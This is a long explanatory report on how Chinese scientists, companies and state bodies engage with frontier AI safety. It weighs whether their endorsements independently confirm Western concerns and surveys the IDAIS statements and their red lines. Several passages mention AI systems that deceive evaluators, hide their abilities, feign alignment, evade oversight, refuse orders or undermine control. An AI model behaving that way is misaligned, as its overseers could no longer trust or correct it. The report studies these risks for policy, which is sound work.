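# Chinese government, academic and company engagement with frontier AI safety, and what it shows about the field

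## Frontier AI safety and the Chinese bodies that take part in it

Frontier AI safety is research and policy work on severe harms from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Most of it concerns catastrophic misuse, such as using a model to help build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. The field took shape mainly in the United States and Britain. Since 2023, Chinese scientists, companies and state bodies have joined it, signing statements about extreme risks, making pledges, founding institutions and running their own experiments.

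People use the term "loss of control" for outcomes of differing severity. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), applies it when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. The Chinese and Western scientists who met in Shanghai in 2025 used a narrower definition. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), they described systems that "come to operate outside of anyone's control" and included catastrophic and existential risk in the definition. An AI office assistant that ignored a stop command for an hour might meet the EU definition but would fall far short of the Shanghai one.

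Alignment is the technical work of getting a model to use its abilities as people intend, and to keep doing so as it becomes more capable. Developers' own reports give some reason to think this is hard. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) cites reports from Anthropic and OpenAI of models that used deception to reach a goal, feigned agreement with human values or evaded oversight. In mid-2025 the paper still called the evidence for catastrophic risk inconclusive.

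An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies the risks of advanced AI, tests for them or coordinates work on them. Britain and the United States announced the first two at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and by February 2025 ten jurisdictions had one. The institutes differ a good deal. Singer and colleagues describe the British and American institutes as testing companies' models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. When France and India announced theirs in January 2025, neither country raised the possibility that advanced AI might be hard to control.

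### The word anquan

The Chinese word anquan (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English speakers tend to use "safety" for accidents and "security" for deliberate threats, though their governments blur the distinction too. Britain's AI Safety Institute, for example, became the AI Security Institute in 2025. In Chinese official usage, anquan also covers the control of political content. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) cites a warning from Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, that when the Communist Party called for AI that is "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", it historically meant national security and sovereign control over AI more than the technical safety of the systems. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, renders the word as "safety/security", as in *AI Safety/Security Governance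 Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

Translating *anquan* as "safety" or "security" can change how a reader classifies a Chinese document. The word appears twice on the cover of *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a bilingual document from the Chinese standards committee TC260. The official English translates it as "safety" in the title and as part of "cybersecurity" in the committee's name. Like Western papers on runaway AI, the framework covers models that deceive their evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse a user's orders. But the same chapter also lists, under "inherent safety risks of AI", the danger that certain countries will use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. Few English-speaking safety researchers would call that a safety risk, though it fits easily under "security". Counting every Chinese document with *anquan* in its title as agreement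 with the Western field would therefore overstate the agreement, while dismissing them all as geopolitics would miss the passage on models that refuse orders.

### A field with few donors, and the argument from China

A handful of Western donors built much of the field, chiefly Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Leclerc, in *Closing the Gap*, adds the Long-Term Future Fund, but estimates that roughly half of its money came from Open Philanthropy. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which compares grants with publications, describes a "one-donor field" until government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. The donors also paid to bring people into the field. According to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Coefficient Giving has a team whose remit is roughly to "increase the amount of talent" in it. Critics therefore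 do not take the field's growth as a sign of intellectual maturity, because if the same few backers pay for the training and for the organisations that hire the trainees, the number of researchers will rise whether or not the ideas are any good. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* adds that researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities may have left behind some of academia's strengths as well as its problems. Still, the donors have not simply dictated what people study. *A genealogy of AI safety* estimates that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, has drawn about 37 times the scientific attention that its roughly $1 million in grants would predict.

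China enters the debate at this point. If people whom the donors did not pay, in a country with reasons to distrust American warnings, came to worry about the same things, then perhaps there is something in the worries. Set out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Donors cannot show that an idea is right by paying more people to work on it.
2. Chinese scientists, companies and officials stand largely outside the circle of Western donors. They have their own funders and their own political masters, and their government wants AI to drive economic growth.
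3. Many of them have nonetheless taken up the field's concerns about catastrophic misuse and loss of control.
4. They would have been less likely to do so if there were nothing in those concerns.

Therefore the concerns are more likely to be sound than Western support alone would suggest.

The conclusion is modest, since "more likely" may mean only slightly more likely. The premise that the two sides share concerns has prominent supporters. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media, disputes this. Even if Clark is right, the argument's strength depends on whether the Chinese actors reached their view independently, and whether they would have stayed quiet if the worry were unfounded.

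Singer and colleagues offer support to both believers and doubters on both points. They date concern about catastrophic risk among Chinese technical experts to at least the late 2010s, well before the international summits. They also see China's counterpart to the safety institutes as an example of ideas from abroad spreading into a different political system, and they think the government backed it mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. To the extent that these ideas came from abroad, China's adoption of them is not an independent discovery.

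Chinese opinion also varies. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* covers a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI, but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. Any argument that uses Chinese opinion as evidence has to include this assessment.

### Who is who

Tsinghua University in Beijing is the intellectual centre of the Chinese discussion of frontier AI safety. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (the highest prize in computing), works there. So does Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, who leads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. The institute's honorary chair is Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. University presidents in China are generally Communist Party officials, so Tsinghua professors are less detached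 from the Party than Western readers may assume.

Shanghai AI Lab is a government-backed research institution whose main job is to support the Chinese AI industry. Safety is not its stated focus, but Elmgren and Guest credit it with SALAD-Bench, a benchmark that tests, among other things, whether a model will help a user with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The lab's director, Zhou Bowen, has spoken publicly about loss of control over AI.

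The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) develops large models with money from the Beijing city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology. It also runs one of China's most prestigious AI conferences and co-hosted the Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series in which Chinese and Western scientists meet and sign joint statements.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It has carried out third-party evaluations of AI since 2018. It also manages an industry alliance, which probably gives it a good deal of influence over companies. In 2026 it invited companies to register for a new round of "Safety/Security Assessments", as Ding translates the term in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

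TC260, which prepared the framework with anquan twice on its cover, writes cybersecurity standards within China's national standards body. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and AI and is the country's main online censor, guided the work. Companies do not have to follow the framework, but the legal scholar Wen Yuheng told China Daily that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they oversee AI products (*Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026). Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly said that the previous version might preview technical standards and perhaps regulation.

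Then there are the companies. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems, which they release with open weights, so that anyone can download and run them. Four developers come up most often in connection with safety:

- Zhipu, now called Z.ai, makes the GLM models and regularly sends people to international gatherings on AI safety.
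- DeepSeek made R1, the reasoning model that shook financial markets in January 2025.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models.
- MiniMax is a start-up from Shanghai.

Concordia AI is a social enterprise in Beijing that works full time on AI safety. It publishes a newsletter and a yearly report on the state of AI safety in China, and hosts a safety forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It also runs a platform that tracks the risks of frontier models, and launched the platform's second version in July 2026. Much of what English-language readers know about AI safety work in China reaches them through Concordia. Its publications were among the first sources Elmgren and Guest searched for Chinese institutions that do the work of a safety institute.

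### Timeline

- 2021: An advisory body to the Ministry of Science and Technology, with Xue Lan as chair, publishes ethical norms for AI that include a call to keep AI always under human control.
- May and October 2023: Chinese academics and industry leaders join a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, on the risk of human extinction from AI. In October Chinese and Western scientists sign the first IDAIS statement.
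- November 2023: China signs the Bletchley Declaration, along with the United States, the European Union, Britain and 25 other countries.
- July 2024: The Third Plenum, a meeting at which the Communist Party leadership sets economic and social policy, adopts the goal of a system to supervise AI anquan.
- September 2024: TC260 publishes the first version of its framework. The second follows on 15 September 2025, as Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, reports.
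- December 2024: Seventeen Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu among them, sign a pledge on AI anquan.
- February 2025: The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions that describes itself as the country's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, makes its debut at the Paris AI Action Summit.
- July 2025: At the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China announces a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposes a global AI cooperation organisation, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*.
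- July 2026: Xi Jinping attends the World AI Conference for the first time, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* records.
- 14 September 2026: TC260 releases version 3.0 of the framework at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).
- 26 September 2026: China and the United States, which opened a dialogue on AI in May, announce after a summit in Washington that they will set up a channel for AI-related incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports.
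- 19 November 2026: In Shenzhen, Xi tells Donald Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*. Trump warns that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

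## When a second endorsement counts as independent confirmation

Suppose a Western scientist says that people could lose control of advanced AI, and a Chinese scientist then says the same. How much the second statement adds to the first depends a lot on how the Chinese scientist came to agree. Philosophers have worked on this kind of problem for decades, mostly using examples about juries, gurus and students who cheat in exams.

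### Three claims to keep apart

Chinese uptake might support any of three claims:

- Severe risks from AI are real.
- The field's methods work, so that its tests find dangerous abilities and its techniques make models safer.
- The field is a mature science, whose results other people can reproduce and whose errors get corrected.

One of these claims can be true without the others. Nineteenth-century doctors who blamed cholera on bad air were right that cholera was deadly and wrong about how it spread. Similarly, AI could be very dangerous even if the field's tests for danger are useless.

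It matters which claim a piece of evidence supports. A scientist who signs a statement about extinction has expressed a view on the risk, but may never have used any of the field's tests. A laboratory that runs a Western safety benchmark has adopted a method, though perhaps only because reviewers expect to see the scores. To support the claim that the method works, someone has to check it against something else, such as whether models that pass later behave well. The claim that the field is mature is the hardest to support, because new institutes and conferences show only that it has grown.

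### What the second endorsement adds

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree, and whether it is reasonable to side with the larger group. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Someone who has heard the guru learns nothing more from hearing one follower or a thousand, even if the guru is excellent and the followers are therefore just as reliable.

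The proof uses Bayes' rule, which is easiest to follow with odds. Odds of 1 to 1 mean a probability of 50%, and odds of 4 to 1 mean 80%. New evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For a second endorsement, both probabilities must take the first endorsement as given. The second endorsement therefore raises the odds only if the second person was more likely to agree with the first if the first was right than if the first was wrong. A blind follower agrees either way, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Goldman shows that the same holds for a follower who agrees only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether the claim is true or false. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

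Most real endorsers fall somewhere between a blind follower and an independent judge. A simple model covers the range. With probability c, the second endorser just repeats the first. Otherwise the second endorser thinks the matter through, and endorses the claim with probability h if it is true and f if it is false. The likelihood ratio of the second endorsement is then

[c + (1 − c)h] / [c + (1 − c)f]

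The c stands both above and below the line because a copier endorses true and false claims alike. Say that h is 0.8 and f is 0.2. If the chance of copying is one half, the second endorser backs a true claim with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the ratio is 1.5. Now start from even odds, and let the first endorser have the same judgement and nobody to copy. The first endorsement multiplies the odds by 4 and brings the probability to 80%. The second takes it from there:

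| Chance of copying (c) | Likelihood ratio of the second endorsement | Final odds | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 to 1 | about 94% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 6 to 1 | about 86% |
| 0.9 | about 1.07 | about 4.3 to 1 | about 81% |

An independent endorser adds 14 percentage points, while one with a 50% chance of copying the first endorser adds less than six. If each endorser has a 90% chance of copying and decides separately whether to do so, it takes 22 of them to match one independent endorser. If they all decide together, as companies might when an industry body gives them a text to sign, even 22 may not be enough.

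The top row multiplies 4 by 4, which is valid only if the two endorsers are independent in the right sense. Fitelson, in *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications*, gives a probabilistic account of independent support and argues that natural constraints on it rule out all but a very small class of Bayesian measures of confirmation. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, gives a usable definition for opinions. Two people are completely independent if learning one person's opinion does not help us predict the other's once we suppose the claim is true, and likewise once we suppose it is false. Independent people can still agree often. Two people who are each right five times out of six will agree at least two thirds of the time, because both are usually right. Agreement between Chinese and Western scientists therefore does not prove that one side copied the other.

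A motive to endorse a claim regardless of its truth lowers the ratio in the same way as copying. A company that wants to please a regulator may sign a safety pledge whether or not it believes in the danger, and the chance that it does so can take the place of c. Copying and motive can also both affect the same endorsement. If each has a 50% chance of determining it, independently of the other, the endorser's own judgement decides in only one case out of four, and the ratio falls to about 1.19.

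Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs that gives some idea of how large such effects can be. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors but only 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. Companies may have picked more promising drugs to study, which would explain part of the gap. Still, a doctor who knows that only one in twenty company-sponsored studies reaches an unfavourable conclusion will learn little from another that doesn't.

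Even an independent endorsement can be weak evidence. Without copying or ulterior motives, the ratio is h divided by f, so an endorser who would back a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 60% of the time gives a ratio of only 1.33. This matters a good deal for loss of control, because no catastrophe of this kind has happened and so nobody in any country has a track record of predicting one. A Chinese physicist who reached a view on the risk without any contact with American researchers could still be guessing.

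Uptake in China can thus be stronger evidence than uptake inside the Western philanthropic network and still be weak. Suppose researchers paid by the network would endorse its claims regardless of the truth with probability 0.9, and their Chinese counterparts with probability 0.7. With the same h and f as in the table, the Chinese endorsement has a ratio of about 1.24 and would raise the probability from 80% to 83%. An endorsement from the network's own researcher has a ratio of about 1.07 and would raise it to 81%. *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, a paper on scientific models, makes a similar distinction between an incremental gain in confidence, which agreement can bring even when the models are not fully independent, and a high absolute degree of confidence, which requires showing that every false assumption is independent.

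### Borrowing an idea and then checking it

The copiers discussed so far don't think at all. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that most people who rely on others are not like this, and that their agreement can count even though it is dependent. In Barnett's retelling of the argument, Chad copies an answer from Beth in a logic exam. If he first goes over her working, the answer has passed a check. If he only satisfies himself that she is good at logic, his decision to copy her is at least some evidence about her. Lackey calls both cases autonomous dependence, because Chad uses his own judgement in deciding to rely on Beth. Only copying without thinking adds nothing, and on Lackey's account someone who does that is not Beth's intellectual equal to begin with.

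Barnett accepts most of these verdicts but explains them differently. In Barnett's view, an opinion adds nothing when we could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions we already had. If Chad double-checks every answer he copies from Beth but never changes any, his checking gives no further evidence to an onlooker who knows this. His agreement would be some evidence if he would catch half of Beth's mistakes, because he might then have disagreed.

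Assume that Chad never spoils a correct answer. He then always agrees with Beth when she is right, and agrees half the time when she is wrong because his check misses half of all errors. His agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2. The endorser in the table who has an even chance of thinking for himself has a ratio of 1.5, so Chad's agreement is stronger evidence, even though he took his idea entirely from someone else.

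Goldman had already allowed that a second believer can add evidence by a route that bypasses the first, such as a separate experiment, or by hearing the first believer's reasons, looking for objections to them and finding that the objections fail. Goldman and Lackey therefore disagree less than they first appear to. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting heads is often a bad idea, but holds that Goldman's general principle about non-independent opinions is false and that the formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. Followers certainly matter in one case. If we don't yet know whether a guru is any good, and careful people looked into it before they signed up, their decision is some evidence about the guru. It is much weaker evidence about each further claim the guru makes.

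As a working rule for the Chinese evidence, someone who borrows an idea and then tests it adds more than someone who signs a statement. The idea that a model might deceive its evaluators came to many Chinese researchers from Western papers. If a Chinese team then looks for deception in a Chinese model, the idea's foreign origin hardly matters, provided that the experiment could have found none and the team was willing to publish that result. A signature on a joint statement meets neither condition unless the signatory did some checking beforehand.

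### Agreement without copying

The opinions of people who have never heard of one another can still be dependent. The best-known argument for trusting large groups is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each of 101 jurors has a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, a majority will be right about 98% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as the jury grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) point out in *Independent Opinions?* that these conditions are special, because opinions usually have common causes besides the truth. A sunny day may make every juror a little more lenient. Misleading shared evidence is a more serious problem. If a team of doctors relies on one pregnancy test that gives a false negative, adding more doctors will only increase the majority for the wrong answer.

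Dietrich and Spiekermann offer a replacement theorem that allows for this. They divide problems into easy ones, where the evidence and circumstances tend to lead people to the truth, and hard ones, where they tend to mislead them. As the group grows, the chance that its majority is right approaches the share of problems that are easy. If three problems in ten are hard, no group, however large, will be right more than 70% of the time.

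Scientists in Beijing and San Francisco read many of the same papers about deceptive models. If those papers are misleading, they will mislead readers in both cities. Endorsements from more readers of the same papers would not reveal the error, though new experiments might.

A shared method undermines independence in much the same way as shared evidence. Barnett imagines millions of people who tell a chick's sex from the way it struts, using a rule that is right 90% of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. Even if they all discovered the rule separately, they would reach the same verdict about any given bird, so a million verdicts are no better evidence than one. Two laboratories that run the same flawed benchmark are in nearly the same position.

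The philosopher of science William Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a result robust if people reach it by several independent routes. If each of three such routes has a 10% chance of leading to error, the chance that all three fail is one in a thousand. But Wimsatt warns that robustness can be an illusion when the routes share something that nobody has noticed.

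The case concerns group selection, the idea that evolution can select among groups of organisms as well as among individuals. Biologists had built twelve mathematical models of it, and almost all implied that it would seldom matter in nature. Then Michael Wade tested it on flour beetles in the laboratory and found a strong effect. He went back to the models and identified five widely shared assumptions, all unrealistic and all unfavourable to group selection. Every model made at least three of these assumptions, and five models made all of them. Wimsatt attributes this pattern to habits of simplification that the modellers shared. Ordinary bias does not explain it, because some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection. Researchers in different countries can share such habits as easily as researchers in one department, and exposing them in this case took a different kind of evidence.

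The variety-of-evidence thesis is the philosophical view that varied evidence confirms a claim more strongly than more evidence of the same kind. Hartmann and Bovens (2001) tested it in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*, using a model of instruments that are not fully reliable. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, they also compared repeated measurements with other strategies, such as calibrating the instrument. Claveau and Grenier summarise the results as showing that more variety does not always bring more confirmation.

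The exception arises because the model assumes that bad instruments give random answers. A random instrument would rarely give ten positive answers in a row, so a long run of them is a sign that the instrument works. Claveau (2013), in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis*, instead treats unreliable sources as systematically biased, and a source biased towards positive answers could easily give ten in a row. With this change, varied evidence regains its advantage over repeated evidence, though Claveau too finds that more independence does not always mean stronger confirmation. A ministry or company with a reason to endorse AI safety is much more like a biased instrument than a random one, so its fifth declaration should add little confidence.

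In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach thinks that formal definitions of independence miss what scientists want from diverse evidence, and proposes an account based on explanation. This suggests assessing an endorsement by listing the other reasons someone might have had for giving it and checking which ones the evidence rules out. When the endorser is an organisation, imitation is one of the first reasons to check.

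### Organisations that copy each other

Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* recounts that in the early 1980s the sociologist Walter Powell noticed students going into the bathrooms in colourful clothes before job interviews and coming out dressed as businesspeople. Their change of clothes was not evidence that business suits improve one's work. Powell and his colleague Paul DiMaggio turned observations like this into a theory of why organisations in the same field grow alike. Their paper *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000) describes three processes. Coercive pressure comes from governments and others an organisation depends on. Mimetic pressure leads organisations that are unsure what to do to copy others that look successful. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members bring the same training and standards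 to every employer.

Each of the three makes an endorsement weaker evidence. Coercion gives an organisation a reason to endorse a claim whether or not it is true. With mimicry, the second endorsement is copied from the first. Shared professional training can produce agreement between organisations that have no contact with each other. DiMaggio and Powell link growing similarity between organisations to conditions that include unclear goals and technical uncertainty. Both are common in AI safety, so we would expect governments to found AI safety institutes partly because other governments had done so. Singer and colleagues' view that Beijing backed its own counterpart mainly to take part in global discussions fits this well.

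However, the theory fits almost too many cases. A government might found the same institute because it wanted to look respectable or because it was sincerely worried. Telling these motives apart requires evidence of conduct that is less likely under imitation, usually because it requires a sacrifice. An institute that exists for show does not need a large testing budget, and a company that signed a pledge for appearances will not want to delay a profitable product over a bad test result. The motive for founding a body also does not settle the value of its later work. People hired by an institute that exists for show may still run a good experiment, which deserves to be judged on its own merits.

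### What a refusal is worth

If endorsing a claim counts as evidence for it, refusing to endorse it must count as evidence against it. Otherwise, asking people could only strengthen the case for the claim, whatever they answered.

In the model from the table, a copier never refuses to endorse a claim, so a refusal can only come from someone judging independently. With h at 0.8 and f at 0.2, such a person refuses a true claim 20% of the time and a false one 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a refusal is one quarter, however high the chance of copying was. This means that dissent from someone under heavy pressure to agree is rare but as informative as dissent from anyone else. If a first endorsement has raised the probability to 80%, one refusal lowers it to 50%. When the chance of copying is 0.9, a second endorsement raises the probability by only one percentage point, while a refusal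 lowers it by thirty. These changes balance out on average because a refusal would happen only about 3% of the time.

In practice, refusals are hard to count. Scientists rarely announce what they have declined to sign, and a missing name may mean that someone disagreed, was busy or was never invited. But signatures alone can mislead. If organisers approach twenty scientists about a false claim, and each has an independent 20% chance of endorsing it, the chance that at least one signs is about 99%. An endorsement by some Chinese scientists is therefore very little evidence for a claim unless we know how many had the opportunity to endorse it and what the others did.

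A fair count includes dissenters, such as the think tank that gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority. To be consistent, someone who would attribute a Chinese refusal to politics, on the grounds that Beijing wants growth and distrusts American warnings, also has to allow that politics may explain a Chinese endorsement.

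## Joint statements signed by Chinese scientists

The Carnegie Endowment found that for most of the five years before 2024, it was unclear whether Chinese scientists shared Western fears of extreme risks from AI. Joint statements were among the first public signs that some of them did.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war (reproduced in *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*). Its Chinese signatories included Zeng Yi, who studies brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the American advocacy group MIRI, Zeng also signed that year's open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council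 that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term.

A one-sentence statement with no reasons or specific demands is easy to sign. The five IDAIS statements are longer, and their signatories ask for much more.

### From Oxford to London

Two of the four people who convened the first IDAIS meeting were Chinese: Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. The others were Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The meeting took place from 18 to 20 October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) includes the statement in English and Chinese. The signatories warned that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction, and saw "a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human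 control altogether".

The signatories asked governments to register powerful models, including open-source copies, and to require independent audits. They wanted operators to immediately shut down any system that crossed a red line, along with every copy, but had not yet defined the red lines. They also wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their research and development budgets on safety. The statement's English version says AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades, while the Chinese version uses the stronger "will" (将), possibly because of a translation error.

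The group defined its red lines in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five:

- **Replication and improvement:** no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create others of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and help.
- **Power seeking:** no AI system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
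- **Weapons:** no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- **Cyberattacks:** no AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that do grave financial damage or comparable harm.
- **Deception:** no AI system should be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it can or will cross any of the other lines.

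The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception prohibit abilities, which developers can try to test for before release. The line on power seeking prohibits conduct, and the word "unduly" leaves a lot of room for argument. The signatories put the burden of proof on developers. They also wanted a country's access to global markets to depend on whether its regulations met global standards. On the second day they presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee of the start-up 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

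The statement from the September 2024 Venice meeting is best known for describing AI safety as a "global public good", something that benefits everyone, whoever pays for it. The English text from Oxford already contained the phrase, but the Chinese text from Oxford had only "common interest" (共同利益). The Chinese text from Venice used the economists' term for a public good (公共产品).

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes new institutions and procedures. National safety authorities would meet in an international body and agree on model registration, incident reports and emergency plans. Before deploying a model above a set capability threshold, a developer would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Governments and philanthropists would also fund research on verification,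 so that states could check developers' claims and perhaps one another's. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* quotes Zhang Ya-Qin as saying that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as a reference when making policy. Zhang co-founded the series and so had some reason to rate its influence highly.

Concordia AI's *Special Edition* points out that earlier statements treated the risks as largely in the future. In Shanghai in July 2025, the signatories wrote that some existing systems had already shown the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They cited examples and case studies of deception. They called for mandatory safety evaluations and monitoring, global red lines with compliance that outsiders could verify, and research on systems that are safe by design. IDAIS reports that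 they later took the statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives.

The London meeting, held at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026, focused on attacks by people using AI. Its statement mentions loss of control only near the end, as a broader future risk. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the signatories expected non-state actors with minimal capacity to gain "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities" within a year. They thought biological misuse was developing in the same way but more slowly, and noted that frontier systems already outperformed PhD-level experts on tasks relevant to pathogen design.

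Their requests were more practical than before. They wanted governments and developers to agree, under a legal compact, on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and delayed release. They asked developers to check the identity of people who use the most dangerous capabilities, and to filter hazardous biological knowledge out of the training data of open-weight models. They also asked governments to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material.

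The signatories in Oxford and Beijing had written of "the coming decades" and "our lifetimes". The London forecast can be checked in April 2027, so it could start a track record for its signatories, although the phrase "certain" capabilities is vague enough that a wrong forecast could be hard to prove. The London signatories also wrote that some frontier systems could now carry out offensive operations that used to take specialists weeks. That sounds close to the Beijing red line on cyberattacks, but they did not mention red lines.

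### The people behind the signatures

IDAIS publishes the names of the signatories for its first four meetings. A second IDAIS list, on the website of the nonprofit FAR.AI, adds Zhang Ya-Qin and the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song to the Venice signatories. The table includes both. It counts people with posts at Chinese institutions, plus the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, who signed without naming a post.

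| Meeting | Signatories | Chinese signatories | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | 13 | 54% |
| Venice, September 2024 | 33 | 12 | 36% |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | 15 | 47% |

The first four statements carry 44 Chinese signatures from 25 people. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed all four, and Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists both as signatories in London too. Xue Lan, Zeng Yi, Fu Ying and Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of BAAI, each signed three of the first four. These six people account for 20 of the 44 signatures, and four of them work at Tsinghua or have led a centre there.

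The other signatories change with the venue. BAAI co-hosted the Beijing meeting and supplied three signatories, but nobody from BAAI signed in Shanghai. Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, were the Chinese hosts there and supplied five of the 15 Chinese signatories. Part of the rise from four Chinese signatories to 15 therefore reflects where the organisers held the meetings, which makes it a poor measure of how far concern has spread among Chinese scientists.

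The new signatories in Shanghai included Wei Kai, who directs the AI institute at CAICT, the think tank inside the industry ministry, and Hu Naying, who works there. People in such posts would probably not sign a text that their ministry objected to. Their signatures are therefore decent evidence that officials tolerated the claim about deceptive systems, but much weaker evidence that the claim is true.

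Few signatories have come from companies. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, and ByteDance's head of research, Li Hang, signed in Beijing. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed in Venice, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the start-up StepFun, signed in Shanghai. Nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba or MiniMax signed any of the first four statements.

### The Science article and the Singapore Consensus

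In May 2024, *Science* published a paper by Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Yao and 22 others, including Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* argued that safety research was lagging and that governments lacked the institutions to prevent misuse and recklessness. Like the Oxford and Beijing statements, it called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. It was a policy argument and reported no new experiments. Because so many of its authors also signed IDAIS statements, it is closer to a fuller version of those statements than to independent support for them.

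The Singapore Consensus draws on a wider group. Its first edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), is a research agenda that came out of a conference Singapore held in April 2025. It includes a section on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab and Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, hold five of the 14 seats on its steering committee.

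People from Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Ant Group contributed to the 2026 edition as individuals, as did people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They added a fourth area, society's resilience to failures and misuse, to the existing three: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after deployment. They also described behaviour that undermines human control as "now a major challenge to safety testing in practice".

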